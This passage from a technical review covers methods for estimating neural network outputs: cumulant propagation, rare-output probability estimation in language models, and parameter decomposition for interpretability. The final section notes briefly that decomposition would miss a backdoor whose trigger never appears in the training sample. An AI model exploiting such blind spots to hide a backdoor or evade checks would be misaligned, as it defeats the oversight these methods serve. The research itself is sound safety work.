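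The ReLU step treats each zᵢ as Gaussian. If zᵢ has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the mean after the ReLU is

E[ReLU(zᵢ)] = μᵢ Φ(μᵢ/σᵢ) + σᵢ φ(μᵢ/σᵢ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and φ(t) is its density at t. For a neuron with mean 0 and variance 1 before the ReLU, the formula gives an average output of 0.399. The average squared output has a similar formula and equals 0.5 for this neuron, so the output variance is 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341.

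To a good approximation, the ReLU multiplies the covariance between two different neurons by Φ(μᵢ/σᵢ)Φ(μⱼ/σⱼ), the product of the fractions of inputs on which each neuron is active. If both neurons have mean 0, this factor is 1/4. The new mean and covariance then go into the next linear layer.

If the network's input is Gaussian, the predicted means after the first ReLU are exact. Errors begin at the second ReLU, because its inputs are weighted sums of ReLU outputs and so are not Gaussian. These errors can be small even when the inputs are far from Gaussian. Suppose a second-layer neuron's input is a single first-layer output minus its mean of 0.399. Half of the input values are then exactly −0.399, but the formula gives a mean output of 0.233, close to the true value of 0.231.

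### Adding higher cumulants

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend the method to cumulants of any order up to a chosen maximum K. Covariance propagation is the case K = 2. They work at the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies the theory of AI alignment. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network that alternates fully connected linear layers with a function such as the ReLU.)

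Linear layers are again exact, because the algorithm only has to multiply each array of kth-order cumulants by k copies of the weight matrix. It expands the ReLU in Hermite polynomials, which are suited to averages over Gaussian variables. It then combines the coefficients with the incoming cumulants and drops the highest-order terms.

For a neuron with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth cumulant κ₄ equals the excess kurtosis, and the first correction to the Gaussian answer is

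E[ReLU(z)] ≈ 0.399 × (1 − κ₄/24)

An excess kurtosis of 0.37 would lower the estimate by 1.5 per cent.

### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues studied networks with n neurons in every layer, standard Gaussian inputs and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. Their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output.

They proved that, for a fixed depth, their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy with about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not the ReLU. The speed-up applies only when the target mean squared error is about 1/n² or smaller. Sampling needs about n² runs to reach an error of 1/n², which is about 65,000 runs at width 256.

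Covariance alone is enough for the least demanding of these targets. Propagating it takes two matrix multiplications per layer, about as much arithmetic as running the network 2n times, and gives a mean squared error of order 1/n². More demanding targets need higher cumulants, which Wu and colleagues store in a factorised form that uses about 1/n as much space.

| Highest order K | What the algorithm tracks | Mean squared error falls as |
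|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means and one average variance | 1/n |
| 2 | Means and covariances | 1/n² |
| 3 | Also third cumulants and one number for the fourth | 1/n³ |
| 4 | Also the fourth cumulants | 1/n⁴ |

In ReLU networks with four hidden layers, the measured errors followed these rates closely at large widths. At small widths, a higher K sometimes made the estimate worse.

Two details are essential. First, the algorithm calculates variances separately from covariances. Applying the covariance rule to a neuron paired with itself would turn a variance of 1 into 0.25 instead of 0.341. The rule's error shrinks with width for two different neurons, because their covariance is typically only about 1/√n, but not for a neuron paired with itself. Second, when K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number that summarises the next order, such as the average variance when K = 1. When Wu and colleagues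 removed both details, the algorithm's error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions matched sampling's accuracy with roughly 10 to 100 times less arithmetic, and in some cases more than 100 times less. With two hidden layers, the reduction was around 1,000-fold. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sampled inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

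These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise them for hardware.

The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They compared the K = 3 algorithm with 5,695 sampled runs, which take a similar amount of arithmetic. Sampling was worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm had a relative error under 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times lower, and beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. It used third cumulants as well as covariances,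 and its success depends on the networks being random and wide.

### Deep random networks

Depth is the main weakness of these methods, even in random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Sampling error does not grow with depth.

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, opened a public challenge to find better methods. The Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the existing ones "break down as the depth grows". The first full phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and allowed about as much computation for each network as 65,000 ordinary runs would take.

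Two participants published detailed contest write-ups of their results, which were not peer-reviewed. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (2026) is by Keenan Pepper, with text written by the AI model Claude Opus 5. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (2026) is by a contestant using the pseudonym skibidi toilet. The table combines their figures, which come from different sets of random networks.

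| Method | Source | Mean squared error | Approximate share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | Pepper | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8% |
| Cumulant method with learned corrections | Pepper | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9% |
| Quasi-Monte Carlo | Pepper | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9% |
| Cumulant method at higher order | skibidi toilet | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 304% |
| Sampling at specially chosen points | skibidi toilet | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 41% |

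Pepper's method therefore had 3.9 times the error of quasi-Monte Carlo for the same amount of arithmetic. The ratio rises to 7.9 if the sampler skips neurons that never fire.

Plain covariance propagation looks better than this comparison suggests. Guessing zero for every neuron gives a mean squared error of about 0.9, so the typical error of covariance propagation is less than 1 per cent of a typical mean activation, even after 32 layers. It takes about as much compute as 500 runs of the network. If the output variance is about 0.2, as the second write-up implies, random sampling would need around 3,000 runs to match its accuracy. Covariance propagation gives a rough answer with little compute, but more compute doesn't improve that answer, whereas a sampler can always add runs.

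Pepper also found that the Gaussian calculation was missing the neurons' skewness and excess kurtosis. Near the last layer, the median neuron had a skewness of about 0.43 in magnitude and an excess kurtosis of 0.37. When Pepper supplied each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants to a Gaussian version of the method, the mean squared error fell from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. A few numbers per neuron would therefore remove most of the error, but nobody has found a way to calculate them with little compute. Propagating the full array of third cumulants would use 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget.

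The most accurate method in the table also uses exact second moments, but only where they are easy to calculate. It samples 66,048 inputs arranged symmetrically on a sphere, then corrects the first-layer means and second-layer variances to their exact values. In one test, an error of 0.2 per cent in those variances made the final mean squared error 4.2 times as large.

The second phase should suit cumulant methods better because its networks are shallower relative to their width. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks are now 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and submissions close on 17 October 2026. The ratio of depth to width has fallen from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where cumulant propagation beat sampling.

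### A sparse input

Sparse features can cause much larger errors than depth does. Suppose a neuron's input z is +10 on 0.5 per cent of inputs, −10 on another 0.5 per cent and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so the Gaussian formula gives a mean ReLU output of 0.399. The true mean is 0.005 × 10 = 0.05, so the formula's estimate is about eight times the true value.

If the neuron has a threshold of 3 and outputs ReLU(z − 3), the Gaussian formula gives a mean of 0.0004, because a standard Gaussian variable rarely exceeds 3. The true mean is 0.005 × 7, or 0.035, about 90 times higher. The Gaussian assumption can therefore cause large errors in either direction. The underestimate may be more relevant to superposition, since a threshold lets a neuron respond to one strong feature but not to weak interference from others.

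Adding the fourth cumulant makes the first estimate worse. The excess kurtosis of z is 97, so the corrected formula gives 0.399 × (1 − 97/24), or −1.21, although a ReLU's output can never be negative. The correction works for inputs that are close to Gaussian, and z is too far from Gaussian.

If the neuron instead adds up many such inputs, its mean output approaches the Gaussian prediction, as expected from the central limit theorem. The table shows the true means when the inputs are independent and the neuron scales their sum to keep the variance at 1.

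| Number of inputs | Mean of ReLU(z) | Mean of ReLU(z − 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.337 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 0.394 | 0.00054 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.00039 |
| Gaussian formula | 0.399 | 0.00038 |

The mean output of a ReLU with a threshold converges to the Gaussian prediction more slowly than that of an ordinary ReLU, because it depends entirely on the tail of the distribution. With 1,000 inputs, the Gaussian formula is within about 1 per cent of the true mean for the ordinary ReLU but still 30 per cent too low for the one with a threshold.

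### Trained networks

Neurons in wide random networks belong near the bottom of this table, but a neuron that has learned to rely on a few sparse features is closer to the top.

The Center makes a similar point about its own algorithm, which starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order departures from it. In a trained network, specific higher-order departures can matter much more. Tracking all of them would take too much computation, so the algorithm would need a way to select which ones to include.

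The researchers propose giving the algorithm extra information, called advice, about which departures to track. A second algorithm would monitor the network during training and update the advice after each gradient step. One version would describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks could still apply. The Alignment Research Center says this version doesn't quite work as stated.

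So far this is only a plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that the center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

Wu and colleagues ran one small training experiment. Because their estimates are differentiable, they could train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising an estimated loss, without sampling any inputs. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the network's weights are no longer random.

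Real text doesn't follow a known formula, so the Center's researchers suggest fitting a distribution to samples of real data and then calculating how the network would respond to it. The simplest choice would be a Gaussian, but that would reintroduce the problem of sparse inputs at the first layer. A language model would therefore need a richer distribution.

Covariance propagation can still work after training, since Fischer and colleagues' digit classifiers lost little accuracy with it. But that test measured typical accuracy, and the errors in the sparse example would be most serious for rare events.

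### Rare outputs of language models

A harmful output that occurs on one input in a hundred million is unlikely to appear in testing but could still occur once the model is widely used, and an attacker could make it far more common. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether such probabilities can be estimated without an enormous number of samples.

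They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of English words. For each combination of model and input type, they picked 256 tokens that the model ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

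The simplest method uses the mean and variance of the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It treats the gap as Gaussian and calculates how often the gap would reach zero. This Gaussian fit was among the worst methods, along with naive sampling, even though Wu and Hilton tuned the fit's parameters using the known probabilities. In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) said that the team had tried to model the scores as Gaussian but found that the bulk of the distribution did not predict its tails well.

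A second method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the covariance but keeps the real values of the activations. It records the final activation on each run, whitens it, and splits it into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. Pairing every component with every remainder turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token, and a sorting step makes it possible to count them without checking each one.

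Recombining the parts is very efficient if they are independent. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an event that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, whose product is 10⁻¹⁸, whereas observing the event directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

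But whitening only makes the two parts uncorrelated, and they can still be dependent. Suppose each part is +1 on 0.5 per cent of inputs, −1 on another 0.5 per cent and 0 otherwise, and the target token appears only when both equal +1. Recombination gives a probability of 0.005², or 1 in 40,000, which is correct if the parts are independent. If they are always active on the same inputs, with independent random signs, the true probability is 1 in 400. If they are never active together, it is zero. The covariance between them is zero in all three cases.

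Importance sampling did best overall, followed by the quadratic method, and both beat naive sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, samples them more often and reweights the results to correct for this. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to work on methods that use activations, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output, which may be very hard for some behaviours.

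Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no such input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. They also find that the quadratic method tends to overestimate rare probabilities, which they attribute to its assumption of independence. They note that language models' activations have heavy tails and outliers, which can survive whitening.

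Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large set of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then shifts copies of these to generate new activations that are at least as close, and repeats the process. If one activation in ten is kept in each of seven rounds, the estimated probability is one in ten million. The shifts follow a distribution that is fitted to the model's activations and has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

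Which method is better depends on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's main measure penalises a tenfold underestimate by 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate by only 1.4, which favours the quadratic method because it tends to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, their method beat the strongest existing method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. The quadratic method could still perform better if underestimates were penalised much more heavily.

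The new method replaces the assumption of independence with the assumption that the fitted distribution matches the real activations. If it doesn't match, the estimates are biased. Both methods also use only the model's final activations, without any information about how the earlier layers produced them.

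## Decomposing weights by their use on each input

The weights contain the computation that the final activations don't show, so interpretability researchers have also tried to split a network into mechanisms by studying how it uses its weights. An early method averaged gradients over all inputs, much as Fisher information does. Later methods try to find which parts of the weights the network needs for each input.

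### The Local Interaction Basis

Whitening leaves a rotation undetermined, and ICA chooses one by looking for non-Gaussian directions. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim et al., 2024) instead chooses the rotation based on how the next layer responds.

The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. At each layer, it runs PCA on the activations, drops directions with almost no variance and whitens the rest. For every input, it then computes the derivative of each feature in the next layer with respect to each direction in the current one. It stacks these derivatives into a matrix with one column per direction and takes the SVD to get the new axes. Finally, it drops any axis with almost no effect on the next layer and scales the others by the size of their effect.

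This SVD is equivalent to PCA on the derivatives without centring, so both steps use second moments. Suppose a whitened layer has two coordinates and the next layer computes 3h₁ + 4h₂. The covariance is the identity, so it has no preferred axis. The derivatives are (3, 4) on every input, so the method returns the direction (0.6, 0.8) and drops the perpendicular direction.

In five small fully connected classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the new basis always needed fewer interactions between layers than PCA did to preserve accuracy. It also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several. The direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole model.

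On addition modulo 113, the gains were less consistent. Across five small transformers, PCA's middle-layer features included about 14 with no apparent effect on the output, compared with three for the new basis. But the known algorithm for this task suggests that features should each follow a single frequency, and the new basis had more such features than PCA in one model, fewer in another and the same number in three.

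In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others were hard to interpret. PCA gave very similar results. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1. The new basis allowed slightly more removals, but the difference was noisy.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues suspect that their main assumption was wrong for language models. Like PCA and standard ICA, their method returns no more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it cannot separate features in superposition. Averaging may also be a problem, because a direction that affects the next layer on few inputs adds little to the average squared derivative. The experiments did not test the effect of averaging.

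### Why activations alone can mislead

The reason for using gradients does not depend on how well this method worked. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that studying activations in isolation tends to find features of the activations rather than of the model. Activations inherit a lot of structure from the data, and later layers may use only some of it.

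The post gives the example of a network that approximates x² with ten hidden neurons. The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional hidden space, given by the output weights. PCA or an SAE would return several directions that describe how the hidden activations vary, and probably none of them would be the direction the output depends on.

A two-neuron example shows why. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the hidden activations be a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x). The network outputs a₁ + a₂ = |x|. PCA's first direction is (1, −1), which accounts for 80 per cent of the variance but has no effect on the output. Sparse coding does no better. At most one neuron is active on each input, so the sparsest description uses the two neurons themselves. The derivative of the output with respect to the activations is (1, 1) on every input, so PCA on the gradients finds the one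 direction that affects the output.

In this example, an analyst could read the direction from the output weights. The post's harder case has 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons contributing to each function. The functions then occupy overlapping subspaces, and the directions that later layers use are no longer obvious.

The same problem can affect features that are easy to interpret. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. SAE training would favour one latent for each combination, because then only one latent is active at a time. Later layers might instead use colour and shape separately, which would take two active latents. We can't tell from the activations alone which description matches the model's computation.

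This is an argument for using information from the rest of the network alongside activations. An analyst can still use an SAE to propose a direction, then change the activation along it to see whether the output responds as expected.

### Gradients as sparse sums

Averaging gradients over inputs brings back the rotation problem, because the average, like the Fisher matrix, is a sum over mechanisms. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) avoids this by keeping each input's gradient separate.

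For each input, they pick another input at random and use the network's output on it as a reference. They calculate how changing each weight would move the first output towards or away from the reference. They cannot use the input's own output, because the difference would be at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero. This gives one vector of derivatives per input, with one entry for every weight.

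The method learns a set of directions in weight space, called subnetworks, and reconstructs each gradient from a few of them. It works much like an SAE trained on gradients instead of activations. Each subnetwork is low-rank to save memory.

Sparsity lets this method distinguish networks that have the same Fisher matrix, such as the two earlier examples whose mechanisms had different gradient directions. If the method is limited to two directions in total and one per input, it must learn the network's own two directions to rebuild every gradient exactly.

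Chrisman and colleagues tested the method on small networks with known mechanisms. In a network that stored five features in two dimensions, the five subnetworks matched the feature directions almost perfectly. The reconstruction error was 19 per cent, which they attribute to interference when several features were active together. In a network that computed ten linear combinations of ten inputs through five hidden units, the reconstruction error was 6.4 per cent, and the coefficients they read from the subnetworks explained 92 per cent of the variance in the true coefficients.

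They also split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter story-writing model into 100 subnetworks. Many of these responded to recognisable patterns, such as "Thank" before "you" or "Once upon" before "a". But the reconstruction error was 40 per cent, and the evidence that the subnetworks were interpretable was mostly a list of examples.

Gradients describe the effect of small changes to the weights, but removing a mechanism is a large change. In a network trained to square its inputs, large changes to the weights along one subnetwork still mainly affected the relevant output. Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every mechanism in a large model.

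The method also averages its reconstruction error over inputs, so a limited set of subnetworks tends to omit rare mechanisms, just as a small SAE omits rare features.

### Components that sum to the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, decompose a network's weights by looking for parameter components, which are vectors in parameter space that each implement one mechanism. In their example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons and layers, but one vector could still describe all the weights involved. Removing that vector should change the output when the model uses the fact and have no effect otherwise.

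Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that must sum to the original weights. As few components as possible should be needed on any input, and each should be as simple as possible, meaning that it spans few layers and has low rank.

On each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps the k components with the largest estimates, adds them together and runs the network with this sum as its weights. Training adjusts the components until the reduced network gives the same output as the original.

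The method recovered the known mechanisms in three kinds of toy model, including one that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. But each component is as large as the whole network, so 1,000 components for a billion-parameter model would contain a trillion numbers. The researcher must also choose k in advance, and gradient estimates of importance can be inaccurate.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address all three problems. They split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, which take far less memory. A small network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The method multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

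m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is uniform between 0 and 1. A necessary subcomponent therefore stays intact, while a removable one can take any strength from zero to full. Training requires the masked network to match the original, and a penalty pushes the importance values towards zero. A subcomponent can thus have low importance only if the network tolerates many different degrees of removal.

### More components than the rank

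SVD also writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but the pieces are perpendicular and their number equals the matrix's rank. Parameter decomposition doesn't require the pieces to be perpendicular, so it can use more pieces than the rank.

The matrix that maps the five features in a pentagon into the plane has two rows, five columns and rank two. Its two singular values are equal, so SVD doesn't determine a unique pair of pieces, and each piece mixes several features. Five rank-one pieces, each containing one column, describe the mechanisms better, because when only one feature is active, the network needs only that feature's piece.

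Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey recovered this decomposition. They allowed 20 subcomponents, and 15 shrank to almost nothing. The other five had an average cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true columns. The older method had also found the directions, but its components were about 10 per cent too short.

This is easier than finding the pentagon from activations, because the five features enter the network as separate coordinates and each direction is already a column of the weight matrix. An analyst who sees only the two-dimensional activations doesn't have that information.

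Given extra components, the method could divide one mechanism into arbitrarily many specialised pieces. To test whether it does, the researchers added an identity matrix in the middle of the toy network. Every input uses this matrix, so the method should find as many subcomponents as the matrix has dimensions. It found two for the two-dimensional network and ten for the ten-dimensional one, even though more were available.

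The random masks explain this result. If the method split a mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one as important on each input, the masks would leave many of the others partly switched on. The combined output would then have the wrong size and direction.

The decomposition still depends on the training settings. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, the older method split the output matrix into about 100 components, while the newer one treated it as a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the older method gave the wrong answer because k was poorly chosen. But their own method also produced about one piece per function when they set the importance penalty too high. They could recognise the error partly because the reconstruction got worse, though a language model has no known set of mechanisms to check against.

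### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a revised method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026). They divided its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert between tokens and activations, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and each token required an average of 205 of them.

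The revised method, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds masks chosen to make the error as large as possible. Suppose that on some input, 50 subcomponents each raise an output by 1 and another 50 each lower it by 1. Removing all 100 leaves the output unchanged, but removing only the 50 that lower it raises the output by 50, a squared error of 2,500. Independent random masks almost never produce this combination, so their average squared error is only about 8. The adversarial version uses gradient ascent to search for such combinations.

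The researchers also added a frequency penalty. Two unrelated mechanisms that run on different inputs can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, and the importance penalty gives no reason to separate them. The new penalty rises slightly faster than the number of uses. If importance is always 0 or 1, a subcomponent needed at n positions in a batch contributes an amount proportional to

n log₂(1 + n)

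One subcomponent needed at 1,000 positions contributes about 9,970 to the penalty. Splitting it into two subcomponents, each needed at 500 positions, reduces this to about 8,970, a drop of 10 per cent.

The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. Keeping only subcomponents with importance above zero raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training computation. With random masks, the loss was 2.84. The selected subcomponents therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour but miss a substantial part of it.

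Stronger adversarial searches did far more damage. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model's predictions after different numbers of search steps.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the divergence is measured in the usual direction, a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens would score at most 10.8, so the last two results are much worse than a uniform guess. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues say that the decomposition is clearly not robust to 160 steps or more, although they argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. The claim that the model can do without any combination of the unneeded subcomponents is only approximately true, and it fails for combinations that a long search can find.

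### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers compared their subcomponents with transcoders, which imitate feed-forward blocks using sparse latents. They replaced all four feed-forward blocks at once and measured the increase in loss. Parameter decomposition gave a smaller increase at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active pieces or by active parameters.

This comparison favoured parameter decomposition, because it was trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match the activations at each layer. When the researchers matched the training objectives, parameter decomposition no longer had a clear lead, though it still transferred better between objectives.

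In an interpretability test, a language model had to find the one example that did not activate a given parameter subcomponent or transcoder feature. The subcomponents did about as well as layer-trained transcoders once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

The methods differed most clearly in how they used extra capacity. In a separate set of runs, the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of active transcoder latents, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The researchers take this as evidence that their method avoids splitting features needlessly. But a flat count does not show that the method found every mechanism, because the count could also level off if the remaining mechanisms were too rare to affect training much.

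Parameter decomposition can also describe mechanisms that transcoders for feed-forward blocks do not cover. In one attention layer, a pair of subcomponents that were active on more than 96 per cent of tokens directed attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect.

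Second moments are still useful for comparing the pieces. The paper includes a data-weighted cosine similarity for circuits in attention layers. A natural way to compare two matrices A and B on real inputs x is to average the inner product of their outputs, which equals tr(A E[xxᵀ] Bᵀ). This average depends on the activations only through their uncentred second moment.

### Mechanisms missing from the data

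Per-input methods address non-identifiability more directly than they address the low weight of rare mechanisms. They can separate mechanisms that an average would mix, but training still minimises an error averaged over inputs, so rare mechanisms have little effect on that error.

The frequency penalty helps a little because it is smaller per use for rare subcomponents. At full importance, a subcomponent needed once in a batch adds 1 to the penalty, while one needed 1,000 times adds about 10 per use. This reduces the penalty for representing a rare mechanism separately, but it doesn't provide more examples from which to learn that mechanism.

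Even a correctly learned subcomponent may not count as in use, because the paper's main threshold is an average importance above one in a million. A subcomponent that is essential on one token in 10 million and unnecessary on all others would have an average importance of only a tenth of that threshold.

A mechanism that never runs in the training sample is a harder case. The method can remove it on every input in the sample without increasing the error, so the error gives no basis for marking the mechanism as important. The method would also miss a backdoor whose trigger phrase is absent from the sample.

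The weights that implement the missing mechanism remain in the decomposition, because its components must sum to the original matrices. The 2026 method puts any difference between the subcomponents and the original weights into a remainder, which it always assigns zero importance. Leaving out this remainder raises the average loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, but the effect on a rare input could still be large. A separate penalty keeps the remainder small, which pushes weights for unseen mechanisms into the subcomponents. If no training input uses those weights, the data give little indication of which subcomponent they belong to.
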